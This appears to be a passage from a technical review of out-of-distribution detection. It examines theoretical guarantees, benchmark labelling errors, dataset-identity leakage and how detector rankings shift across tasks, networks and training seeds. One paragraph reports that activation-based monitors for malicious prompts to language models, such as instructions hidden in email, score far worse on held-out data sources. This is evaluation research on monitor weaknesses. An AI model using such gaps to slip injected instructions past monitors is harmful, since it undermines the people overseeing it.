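A bounded nominal support is the easiest condition to meet, because pixel values have a fixed range and developers can scale text representations to a fixed length. But the number of training examples needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a support ten times as wide as τ in only ten dimensions, the proof's formula gives about 10^21 examples for a risk of 5%. This is an upper limit, so real data may need far fewer, but the proof does not guarantee success with fewer.

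Smoothness means that a density cannot rise faster than a known rate. If the OOD density is zero at every nominal input and rises slowly from there, few OOD inputs can lie close to nominal ones. A camera fault that always produces the same faulty frame would violate this smoothness assumption, as would a spam campaign that repeats one message. If instead the nominal density is smooth, the detector can accept only inputs from regions where training examples are plentiful, and it will wrongly reject few nominal inputs at the sparse edges.

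Convexity requires every point on the line between two nominal inputs to be nominal too. Ordinary photographs don't meet this requirement, since the average of two street scenes is a double exposure. When sentences are represented numerically, the midpoint between two of them need not correspond to any sentence. Convexity may be more realistic for the features inside a network, but someone would have to show that for the network in question.

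Every guarantee in the table requires an assumption about the OOD inputs, even if it is only that they never coincide with nominal ones. Developers cannot verify that assumption from nominal data.

A different guarantee is possible if the detector sees unlabelled inputs from actual use before it decides what to reject. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) train a classifier, then look for others that agree with it on the training data but disagree with it on many of the new inputs. They reject the inputs on which the classifiers disagree. If the correct labelling rule does not change and comes from a known family of finite VC dimension, this method ensures few wrong answers on inputs from any distribution and few rejections of inputs like the training data. It may still reject most of the new inputs. The method suits a service that reviews a day's uploads overnight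 better than a car that has to judge each frame immediately.

Unlabelled data cannot guarantee detection either. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describes two cases that produce identical unlabelled streams. In the first, a harmless change makes some unusual nominal inputs more common. In the second, OOD inputs that resemble them arrive instead. If 5% of the stream in the second case is OOD, a detector that keeps false alarms to 10% in the first can catch at most 69% of those OOD inputs. This is consistent with the result of Goldwasser and colleagues, who count false alarms only on the original distribution, so their algorithm can reject inputs that have changed harmlessly.

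### Why detectors still do well on benchmarks

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between nominal and OOD inputs. They give ImageNet and ImageNet-O, a common OOD test set for ImageNet, as an example. They also point out that their theorems concern the worst domain in a space, while benchmark builders do not choose domains to defeat a particular detector. Both explanations are plausible but unproven, and Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their theory does not yet explain why detectors succeed across many applications.

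If a good score is due to separation, it may depend on a property that the deployment lacks. Suppose a detector accepts anything within a distance of 2 from a training example. On a benchmark whose OOD inputs all lie at least 5 away, it catches every one. If an unexpected condition produces inputs 1.5 away, it catches none of them, and its false alarm rate on nominal data doesn't reveal the misses.

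Separation also depends on how the detector represents its inputs. House numbers belong to the "far" group for CIFAR-10, yet ODIN missed half of them in tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. Inputs that look very different to a person may be close together in a network's features or confidence scores.

### Can a cat-and-dog classifier recognize an aeroplane?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers have a basic flaw. A network trained to separate cats from dogs needs to learn only the features that distinguish them. If an aeroplane has some features typical of cats, the network may confidently classify it as a cat. Softmax confidence measures uncertainty about which known class is right, and a distance score measures whether the features are unusual. Neither directly measures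 whether the input comes from another distribution.

In one experiment, a network trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. It was 95% accurate on its three classes, but the Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from images of those classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely.

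Li and colleagues also tested how much information the features of ImageNet classifiers contain. For each OOD set, they trained a linear classifier on labelled nominal and OOD features, which a real detector would not have. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the harder sets from nominal data. They call the remaining error irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it somewhat. Restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the most useful feature directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but choosing those directions required OOD data, and directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others.

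Confidence scores can be low for nominal images and high for OOD ones. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are nominal but produce high uncertainty, and the scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, confidence-based scores accepted over 60% of OOD images on average at a threshold that accepted 95% of nominal ones.

A text model was trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other. At the same threshold, it accepted over 95% of pairs from SNLI, a similar collection. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because SNLI uses the same three labels. The model may label many of its pairs correctly, in which case accepting them could be right.

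Adding an "anything else" class helped only with OOD inputs that resembled the examples in that class. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognized bottles and cans as OOD but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

The best reply is that few developers now need to start from a network that has seen only cats and dogs. A model pre-trained on a broad range of images will probably represent aeroplanes differently from cats, even if its final layer distinguishes only two animals. Li and colleagues accept that such pre-training generally helps. With the largest model they tested, trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on a difficult ImageNet test fell to a little over 5%, though the best practical detector still did considerably worse. Their argument therefore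 shows that a classifier's features can lack the necessary information, but how often they do depends on the model and the inputs. *Position*, the conference version of the paper, has a narrower title that refers only to supervised classifiers, which fits this evidence better.

Some poor scores also have a simpler cause, an error in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose OOD set included a class that the model had trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents the finding as complementing the critique by Li and colleagues, not rebutting it.

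How much broad pre-training helps depends on the kind of novelty. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tests a detector that uses features from a broadly trained "teacher" model on eight single-domain benchmarks, covering domains such as fashion. Its average FPR@95 was 1.09% on images from outside the domain, but 81.21% on unseen classes from the same domain, which share the training data's style and imaging method.

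## Do the benchmark datasets measure novelty or something else?

The detector in *Beyond the Class Subspace* caught nearly everything from outside its domain but missed most of the new classes inside it. It may have reacted more to the style of the pictures than to their content. Most benchmarks can't separate the two effects, because they pair image collections that differ in both style and content. Their scores also depend on labelling errors and on which examples developers used to fit the detector. Some of these faults understate a detector's performance and others overstate it, so readers can't correct published results by a fixed amount.

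### Known objects in the OOD images

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set for ImageNet should contain no images of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each commonly used set. Leaving unclear cases aside, they found ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, a set of scenery, and in 57.0% of those from Species, a set of living things. The share was 41.6% for SSB-hard, a set of classes closely related to ImageNet's, but 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for a set of plants.

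Some of the errors come from overlapping categories, such as the hayfield class in Places and the hay class in ImageNet. Other errors occur because a picture shows something besides what its label names. Some photographs of table knives also show a plate, and many of the "striped" textures are photographs of zebras. Plate and zebra are both ImageNet classes.

These errors raise the measured miss rate. If a share c of the OOD set really shows known classes, the rate is

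c × a + (1 − c) × m,

where a is the share of known-class images that the supervisor accepts and m is the share of true OOD images that it accepts. For Species, c is 0.57. A perfect supervisor whose threshold accepts 95% of nominal images would accept about 95% of the known-class images and none of the others, so its FPR@95 would be 0.57 × 95% = 54%. Suppose a weaker supervisor overlooks objects in the background. It accepts only 60% of the known-class images, and it also accepts 10% of the true OOD ones. Its FPR@95 would be 0.57 × 60% + 0.43 × 10% = 38.5%, so the benchmark would rank it above the perfect one.

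Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found real examples of this. A vision transformer, a newer type of image network, recognized the oranges behind a flying fox with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a miss. ResNet-50, an older network, classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with confidence low enough for the supervisor to reject the image, so the benchmark counted a success. When the researchers removed the known-class images from their Species sample, the transformer's FPR@95 fell by 25.6 points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis detector, so the contamination had hidden part of the Mahalanobis detector's advantage.

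"Orange" might be an acceptable answer for the flying-fox picture in a photo-tagging service but not in a wildlife survey. NINCO avoids this problem by leaving such images out. Its builders looked at every candidate image themselves and discarded it if a known object was even partly visible or if they were unsure.

### New objects in the nominal images

The benchmarks' nominal data contains errors too. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which most ImageNet benchmarks use as nominal test data. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed no ImageNet class at all.

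In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) turned some of these mistakes into an OOD set. They began with 2,597 images that the relabelling had left without a class. Two annotators judged each image independently, using a description from a language model, a reverse image search and a list of the ImageNet classes the image most resembled. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed. An image qualified only if the annotators could name its object and the name lay outside the 1,000 classes. One such image shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Of the 2,597 images, 655 from 522 classes qualified, 962 showed an ImageNet class, and the annotators could not decide on the remaining 980.

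Fi-ImageNet-1k is much harder than the earlier sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the most accurate of their supervised models, and reported the lowest FPR@95 for each OOD set. It ranged from 1.2% to 48.2% on eleven older sets, and was 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Sampling error cannot explain the higher rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k, since the 95% margin of error for 655 images is less than 3.9 points.

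The comparison doesn't distinguish between two plausible explanations. Images imported from another collection may carry traces of their origin that a detector can use, whereas these 655 went through the same collection process as the nominal ones. They are also unusually deceptive, because people had already approved each of them as a member of an ImageNet class. More than half show a close relative of the class on the original label, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. The score of 65.0% is therefore a poor guide to how often a supervisor would miss less deceptive objects.

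Models that match images to text can compare a picture with the names of classes outside ImageNet as well as those inside it. In one experiment, when a language model supplied a list of plausible outside names, the best FPR@95 was about 51%. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the objects in the 655 images, one model reached 6.0%. Its features could distinguish most of the new objects when it had the right names, which suggests that the detectors lack information about which objects to look for.

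Benchmarks that still count these 655 images as nominal are only modestly affected. A threshold that accepts 95% of the validation set rejects 2,500 images, all of which count as false alarms. If a supervisor rejects 35% of the 655, about 230 of those false alarms, or roughly 9%, are correct rejections.

### A training class with an OOD label

A more serious labelling error can push a detector's score below chance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* corrected such an error in a benchmark that uses Tobacco, a collection of scanned documents. The benchmark counted memos as OOD, even though the network had trained on memos and the detector's examples of nominal documents included them. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, meaning that it rated a memo as more typical than a nominal document in about two-thirds of pairs.

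The first correction kept the network and the detector but replaced the memos in the test with advertisements, which were not in the training data. The AUROC rose to 0.936. The second kept memos as the OOD class but deleted them from the training data. This raised the AUROC to 0.911, averaged over five newly trained networks. A classifier with access to the labels separated memos perfectly before this correction and slightly less well (0.985) afterwards, so memos had not become easier to distinguish.

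Retraining changes the network as well as the detector's examples, so a further experiment on CIFAR images kept the network fixed and removed the supposed OOD class only from the data used to fit the detectors. In 20 comparisons, the better of two standard detectors had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class included, and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. The effect therefore came from the examples used to define what is nominal for the detector.

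Comparing the two kinds of score is also an easy way to check for leaks. If a classifier with labels separates the OOD class almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.95) but ordinary detectors stay below 0.65, the class may have leaked into the nominal data. This rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and one of 32 clean settings. It flagged only one of 24 standard pairings of network and OOD set, a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, which is hard for other reasons. Standard benchmarks that take their OOD images from another collection therefore seem free of such leaks. The risk is mainly for people who make their own test by holding out some classes of a single dataset.

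A score can fall below chance without a leak. *Testing the Test* (2026) examines benchmarks that reserve one class of a dataset as the anomaly. If that class lies in a region of feature space crowded with normal examples, many anomalies get low anomaly scores while some unusual normal examples get high ones, and the ranking can reverse. Fixing this requires a different class or representation, because retraining without the class would not remove the overlap.

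### Recognizing the dataset

Image collections differ in resolution, framing, compression and subject matter, and a detector can exploit any of these differences. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) warned that researchers who trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against whole other collections might only be "getting better at distinguishing such idiosyncrasies". Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected that such tests require a detector to separate CIFAR's dogs from ImageNet's dogs. When they regrouped the images by meaning, existing detectors performed much worse.

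In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much better a detector performs when it is fitted using the dataset it will be tested on. Developers fit some detectors' settings using OOD examples, and normally check the result on other images from the same OOD dataset. This check shows whether a detector has memorized individual images, but not whether it has learned to recognize the dataset, because the new images come from that dataset too.

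They therefore fitted each detector in two ways, using the same nominal data. For the usual score, they fitted it on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. For the held-out score, they fitted it on the other OOD datasets in the benchmark and used the same test images. The table shows the average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

| What the detector fits on OOD data | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out |
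|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, chosen on a designated validation set | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| A linear score on 13 summary measurements | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| A linear score on all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear score on all features seemed much better, but on an unfamiliar dataset it was worse than no fitting at all. The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the same kind of detector had an FPR@95 of 5.0% by the usual method and 35.3% on a held-out dataset. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 26.2% and 79.8%.

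Geometry explains the loss for linear scores. Picture the nominal features as a cloud and the OOD features as a second cloud some distance away. Let Δ be the shift from the centre of the first cloud to the centre of the second, in units of their common spread. Let θ be the angle between this shift and the average shift of the other OOD datasets. A detector fitted on the dataset itself can look straight along Δ, which gives a separation of ‖Δ‖. A detector fitted on the others looks along their average direction and gets only ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The loss is

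‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ).

For example, if the clouds are 3 units apart and the angle θ is 60°, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5. If the clouds are bell-shaped, the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86. If the datasets all lay in the same direction, θ would be zero and there would be no loss. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.975 with the measured loss.

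The main control experiment tested what makes the directions differ. Each detector received an image's distances to the centres of all the known classes. One version listed the distances in class order, so the detector could learn, say, that images from a set of textures tend to lie near the honeycomb class. The other sorted them from smallest to largest, which hid the classes they belonged to. Both versions used the same numbers and fitting method. With the classes visible, the usual ImageNet AUROC was 8.3 points above the held-out one, compared with 3.1 points when they were hidden. The gaps for CIFAR-100 were 16.8 and 6.8 points. The version with visible classes had the larger gap on all 17 networks.

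The number of parameters mattered less. Lee and Kang took a detector with 13 measurements as input and increased its parameters from 13 to about 540,000. Its usual AUROC rose by 1.3 points, while its held-out AUROC fell slightly.

These results do not discredit every published detector. Many fit nothing on OOD data, and the common practice of choosing one constant on a designated validation set caused no inflation on average. Contamination may explain part of the loss in the ImageNet tests, since they included SSB-hard, in which *In or Out?* had found many known classes. It can't explain all of it, because the linear score on all features lost 7.6 points on the carefully checked NINCO as well. The loss shrank as more datasets were used in the fit, and it was still shrinking when no more were available. Developers with many varied OOD collections may therefore lose less than the table suggests.

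The same problem affects monitors for language models. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied classifiers that use a model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts, such as instructions hidden in an email. The benchmark contained about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time.

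Six of those datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well just by recognizing the source. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. But datasets with both kinds of prompt still showed a considerable gap, so the one-sided datasets don't fully explain it. These monitors learn from labelled attacks and are not strictly OOD detectors, but their developers also need them to work on sources missing from the benchmark.

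### Separating new classes from new styles

Holding out a dataset shows how much a detector relies on having seen it, but not whether the detector reacts to new objects or to a new style of picture, because an unseen dataset usually has both. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built a dataset that keeps the style nearly constant by taking images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 ImageNet classes come.

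ImageNet-OOD leaves out the known classes and any broader or narrower versions of them. Frozen dessert is excluded, for example, because ice cream is a known class. The dataset also leaves out all living things, because the category tree behind ImageNet classifies them inconsistently. It does not list cattle under herbivores, for instance. A manual check then removed classes that people can't reliably tell from known ones, such as violas, which are easily mistaken for violins. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

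They compared nine detectors on 13 networks, and most of the recent progress disappeared. The table gives the average AUROC for softmax confidence and some later methods on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, and on the new set.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM (features and logits combined) | 0.889 | 0.798 |
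| ASH-B (simplified activations) | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B was 5.5 points better than softmax confidence. On ImageNet-OOD it was slightly worse, and no detector beat softmax confidence by as much as one point.

The newer detectors apparently responded to style. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky mixed photographs of new classes with sketches of known ones, ViM scored the new class as more likely to be out-of-distribution in only 32% of pairs, compared with 46% for softmax confidence. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's confidence at about 98%, but ViM rated the original as more familiar than over 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images and the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62%.

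They also applied the detectors to networks with random weights. These networks have not been trained, so no image should be more novel than another, and the AUROC should be about 0.5. It was about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors consistently treated blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as nominal. A benchmark with blurred images therefore partly measures a reaction to blur that has nothing to do with training.

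Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe a similar dependence on colour. They tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks with foreign objects or marks in the images. Subtle marks were usually easier to detect if they resembled the region the classifier relies on, for example in colour. The researchers then changed only the colour of the marks to rule out other differences between the images. A supervisor may thus catch a mark in one colour and miss the same mark in another.

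Reacting to style isn't always a defect, as the foggy highway example showed. The ImageNet-OOD results weaken the narrower claim that newer detectors had become better at noticing new kinds of object. This conclusion doesn't cover animals or plants, because the dataset contains none.

Scores on ImageNet-OOD have since risen a great deal. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best detector on EVA02-L reached an AUROC of 0.962. However, EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD classes, before its final training on the 1,000 nominal classes, so it had probably seen many of the classes that counted as out-of-distribution in the test. It is unclear how much this helped. *In or Out?* found no substantial extra benefit from such pretraining on NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K. Even so, a test on classes from a network's earlier training can't show how the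 network reacts to something it has never encountered.

### What cleaning achieves

Checking images, holding out datasets and keeping the style constant all make a score a better measure of out-of-distribution detection. A low miss rate on NINCO is good evidence that a supervisor rejects images of the 64 classes in that dataset, but these classes are not a random sample of what may turn up in use, and 35 of them come from the Species dataset.

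A pre-trained ConvNeXt network with the Mahalanobis detector, one of the better combinations on NINCO, accepted every completely black, white or grey image in a separate test. A covered lens or a broken camera could easily produce such images. *In or Out?* recommends reporting these simple tests separately and publishing the miss rate for every class alongside the average. Operators can then check the conditions they expect to meet. On NINCO, the most accurate detector's average hid a 98% miss rate on Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions.

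## How much does the choice of benchmark change a supervisor's reported performance?

Even on test sets without labelling errors, a supervisor's score depends heavily on which conditions the test contains. Weiss and Tonella compared supervisors on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet. They used ordinary classifiers, classifiers with Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of 50 networks, and Bayesian networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Each kind of network offers three or four ways to calculate an uncertainty score, which makes 15 supervisors in all. On ImageNet they used pre-trained networks, so they could test only the ordinary and dropout versions.

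The table shows the results for the simplest supervisor, softmax confidence on an ordinary classifier, per 100 corrupted OOD images in each task. Its threshold allowed a 10% false alarm rate on nominal data. The counts were calculated from the published accuracies and acceptance rates, then rounded.

| Corrupted test set | Wrong answers without a supervisor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
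|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 24 | 22 | 29 |
| Traffic signs | 22 | 20 | 10 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 36 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

The same method caught about nine in ten errors on digits and traffic signs but only half of them on CIFAR-10. On the digits, it also rejected more correct answers than wrong ones. A paper that tested it only on traffic signs would make it look much better than a paper that used only CIFAR-10, even though both would describe their test inputs as out-of-distribution.

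No supervisor was best on every task and at every threshold. The ensembles led on CIFAR-10, but on digits three of their four scores ranked around tenth or lower out of 15, behind all three scores from an ordinary classifier. The Bayesian networks did worst overall. They were also hard to train, and the first attempts on traffic signs reached only 6% accuracy.

Many of these differences in rank reflect tiny differences in score. With corrupted images and a target of 1% false alarms, the S1 score (the harmonic mean of acceptance rate and accuracy on accepted inputs) varied by at most 0.09 between supervisors on any one task. Weiss and Tonella conclude that the choice of supervisor is not critical. The choice of test mattered more in their data, where the S1 score for softmax confidence alone ranged from 0.69 on ImageNet to 0.90 on CIFAR-10.

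### Why the best detector changes

Differences between detectors can also be very large. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) built two small artificial datasets, and a softmax detector does better on one while a distance detector does better on the other.

Suppose a classifier assigns negative numbers to one class and positive numbers to another. Its confidence at x is 1/(1 + e^−|x|), which grows with distance from the boundary at 0. In the first case, nominal inputs lie between 1 and 3 or between −1 and −3, and the OOD inputs lie near 10. The classifier is at most 95% confident about nominal inputs but over 99.99% confident about the OOD ones. Ranking inputs by softmax confidence therefore places every OOD input as more familiar than every nominal one, which gives an AUROC of 0. A distance detector easily detects the OOD inputs, because they are about 7 away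 from the nearest training example.

In the second case, the training examples are at ±1, ±5, ±9 and ±13, and the OOD inputs lie near 0.5. The classifier's softmax confidence is only 62% at 0.5 but 99.9% for a new nominal input at 7, so it separates the two correctly. But the nominal input is 2 away from the nearest training example and the OOD input is only 0.5 away, so the distance detector wrongly flags the nominal input instead of the OOD one.

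On the first of the two-dimensional datasets that Tajwar and colleagues used, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0 and the distance detector had 1. On the second, softmax confidence had 1 and the distance detector had 0.325. Both underlying classifiers labelled the nominal test data perfectly, so the detectors' failures could not be predicted from classification accuracy. Developers can check how widely their nominal data are spread, but not whether unexpected inputs will fall near the decision boundary or far beyond the data.

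The same thing happens, less dramatically, with real images. Tajwar and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers, and formed 16 pairs of nominal and OOD datasets. No detector beat any other on all 16. The distance-based Mahalanobis detector beat the softmax-based ODIN on 12 pairs, but when the networks and detectors had only a tenth of the training data, it beat ODIN on only three. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the features being hard to estimate from few examples. They conclude that OOD detection is too broad a problem to have one best method, and suggest that researchers look for narrower settings in which the results are consistent.

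### Forty methods on the same benchmarks

Part of the inconsistency could come from researchers tuning and testing their methods differently. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by running 40 methods under one protocol, and still found no single best method.

Nearest-neighbour distance outperforms ASH, a method that simplifies a network's inner activations, on one benchmark and falls behind it on another. On the near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.906 and ASH had 0.753. On the near-OOD images for ImageNet, nearest neighbours had 0.711 and ASH had 0.782. The ImageNet network was larger, which may explain some of the reversal, but ASH was also slightly ahead on a 200-class version of ImageNet, where the network had the same small design as for CIFAR-10. Changing the network can matter as much as changing the images. ASH's lead on ImageNet disappeared when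 a vision transformer replaced the convolutional network.

A detector can also score higher when a benchmark's test images resemble the ones it was trained on. Outlier exposure trains the classifier with extra images that stand for "none of the known classes". For CIFAR-100, it had the highest AUROC on the near-OOD images (0.883), but its AUROC on the far-OOD images was 0.814, and several methods without such training did better. Zhang and colleagues point out that the extra training images resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets.

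How a benchmark treats covariate shift also changes the results, even when the OOD images stay the same. When the researchers also counted corrupted and restyled pictures of the ImageNet classes as nominal, the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The AUROC of MOS, a method that sorts the classes into broader groups, fell only from 0.729 to 0.662. Softmax confidence is therefore the better detector if these pictures are absent or count as unusual, but MOS is better if they count as nominal.

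### Other ways for an input to be unusual

Most of these benchmarks test only for new classes. *Expecting The Unexpected*, by Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, introduced a broader one called BROAD, whose 12 datasets represent five kinds of shift from ImageNet: new classes, adversarial images (altered slightly to make a network err), computer-generated images, corrupted images, and photographs that show two or more known classes. The last kind matters because a classifier that assigns one label per image might label a photograph of a knife and a hat as a hat.

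The table gives the AUROC of four detectors on a vision transformer. The last row is a combination of eight detection scores.

| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corrupted | Several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| ViM (features and logits) | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
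| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Combined scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The Mahalanobis detector that uses all layers was excellent on corrupted images, but in about three-quarters of pairs it scored a photograph with several known classes as more normal than an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The version that uses only the last layer had the best average of any single detector on this network but the third-worst on ResNet-50. Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that detectors reliably catch only the unexpected inputs "they have been specifically designed to expect".

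Their remedy is to fit a model to the combinations of scores that nominal images produce, and flag an image if its combination is improbable, even when no single score is extreme. On the vision transformer, this raised the average AUROC over the five kinds of shift from 0.78 for the best single detector to 0.84. On ResNet-50 it rose only from 0.72 to 0.74, and the combined detector was still poor at detecting several classes in one picture. The slowest combination took about 14 times as long as running the network once, although a faster version added only about a quarter to the running time. Combining scores makes a supervisor less dependent on one kind of shift, but the results still depend on which five kinds were chosen for the test.

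Some inputs are difficult without being unfamiliar. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) generated pictures that belong to two classes at once, such as a digit that is both a 0 and a 7. They added similar pictures to the training data so that ambiguity would not be new to the classifier. They then tested 16 supervisors on ambiguous, adversarial, corrupted and invalid images. The invalid images were photographs of clothes for the digit classifier and digits for the clothes classifier. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for the digit classifier first and the clothes classifier second.

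| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Ensemble (average confidence) | 0.97 / 0.90 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.64 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

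Of the four detectors, the Mahalanobis detector is the best on the two sets of invalid images combined and the worst on ambiguous images. Its low scores on ambiguous images are expected, because it measures unfamiliarity and those images were familiar. But even a good classifier gets about half of the ambiguous images wrong, so a developer who needs to catch errors would want to reject them.

The most striking results came from the autoencoder on invalid images. It detected clothes almost perfectly when trained on digits, but did no better than chance at detecting digits when trained on clothes. Weiss and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned to rebuild complicated pictures can also rebuild simple ones. Testing in only one direction would therefore make the supervisor look either near-perfect or useless. Weiss and colleagues recommend that developers who want to cover all four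 kinds of input use several different supervisors.

### How the network was trained

A detector's benchmark result also depends on the trained network it is tested with. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detectors across two network designs, several training methods, and OOD datasets sorted into near, middle and far. On a convolutional network, scores based on logits performed best for near OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features did better as the images became less similar to the training data. This pattern did not appear on a vision transformer, where methods that measure how badly a simplified model reconstructs the features tended to perform best.

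Even the way the datasets were grouped affected which detectors performed best. With CIFAR-100 and the transformer, splitting the datasets into near and far groups left eight detectors statistically tied in the far group. When the datasets were split into three groups, one detector led in the middle group and two others led in the far group.

If rankings change in a regular way, developers might be able to predict them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly each network's features cluster by class, and used only those measurements to shortlist about eight of 22 detectors. They fitted the method on one convolutional design and tested it on another. For each network, they calculated how far the best detector on the shortlist fell behind the best of all 22. This gap was 55% smaller for near OOD images, and 80% smaller for far ones, than if they had always used the best single detector.

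These gains are overstated because each shortlist is scored by its best member, then compared with a single fixed detector. Random shortlists of the same size achieved over half of the improvement. The developer must also still choose among the eight detectors, and the method does not indicate which is best for a condition that has not yet occurred. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, the recommended shortlists did about as well as random ones. Feature geometry therefore helps explain why rankings change, but so far it predicts them well only between closely related networks.

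Detector rankings can also differ between two networks of the same design. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 repeatedly and changed only the random seed, which determines settings including the starting weights. Its accuracy barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points around 92.7%. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of nominal images, the nearest-neighbour detector's detection rate on house numbers differed by 47 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Its rank among seven detectors varied from second to seventh.

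The choice of data augmentation, meaning the random changes that developers make to training images, had a similar effect. The same detector caught 51% of house numbers after training with shifted and rotated images, but only 0.1% after training with images that had patches blacked out. The classifier's accuracy was also lower with the blacked-out patches, at 89% compared with 95%, but that difference is far too small for a developer to infer that the detector would miss nearly every house number.

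These effects also depend on the OOD set. When Szyc and colleagues tested the same networks with CIFAR-100 instead of house numbers as the OOD set, the seed hardly affected the order at the top, and softmax confidence, the largest logit and the energy score always took the first three places. Drawing a different random sample of OOD images from the same collection also had almost no effect on the rankings. Researchers can therefore learn more about whether a detector's lead is real by training the network several times than by adding more images of house numbers.

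### How rare OOD inputs are

A supervisor can keep exactly the same detection and false alarm rates in use as on the benchmark and still disappoint its operator. Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct, or precision, is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

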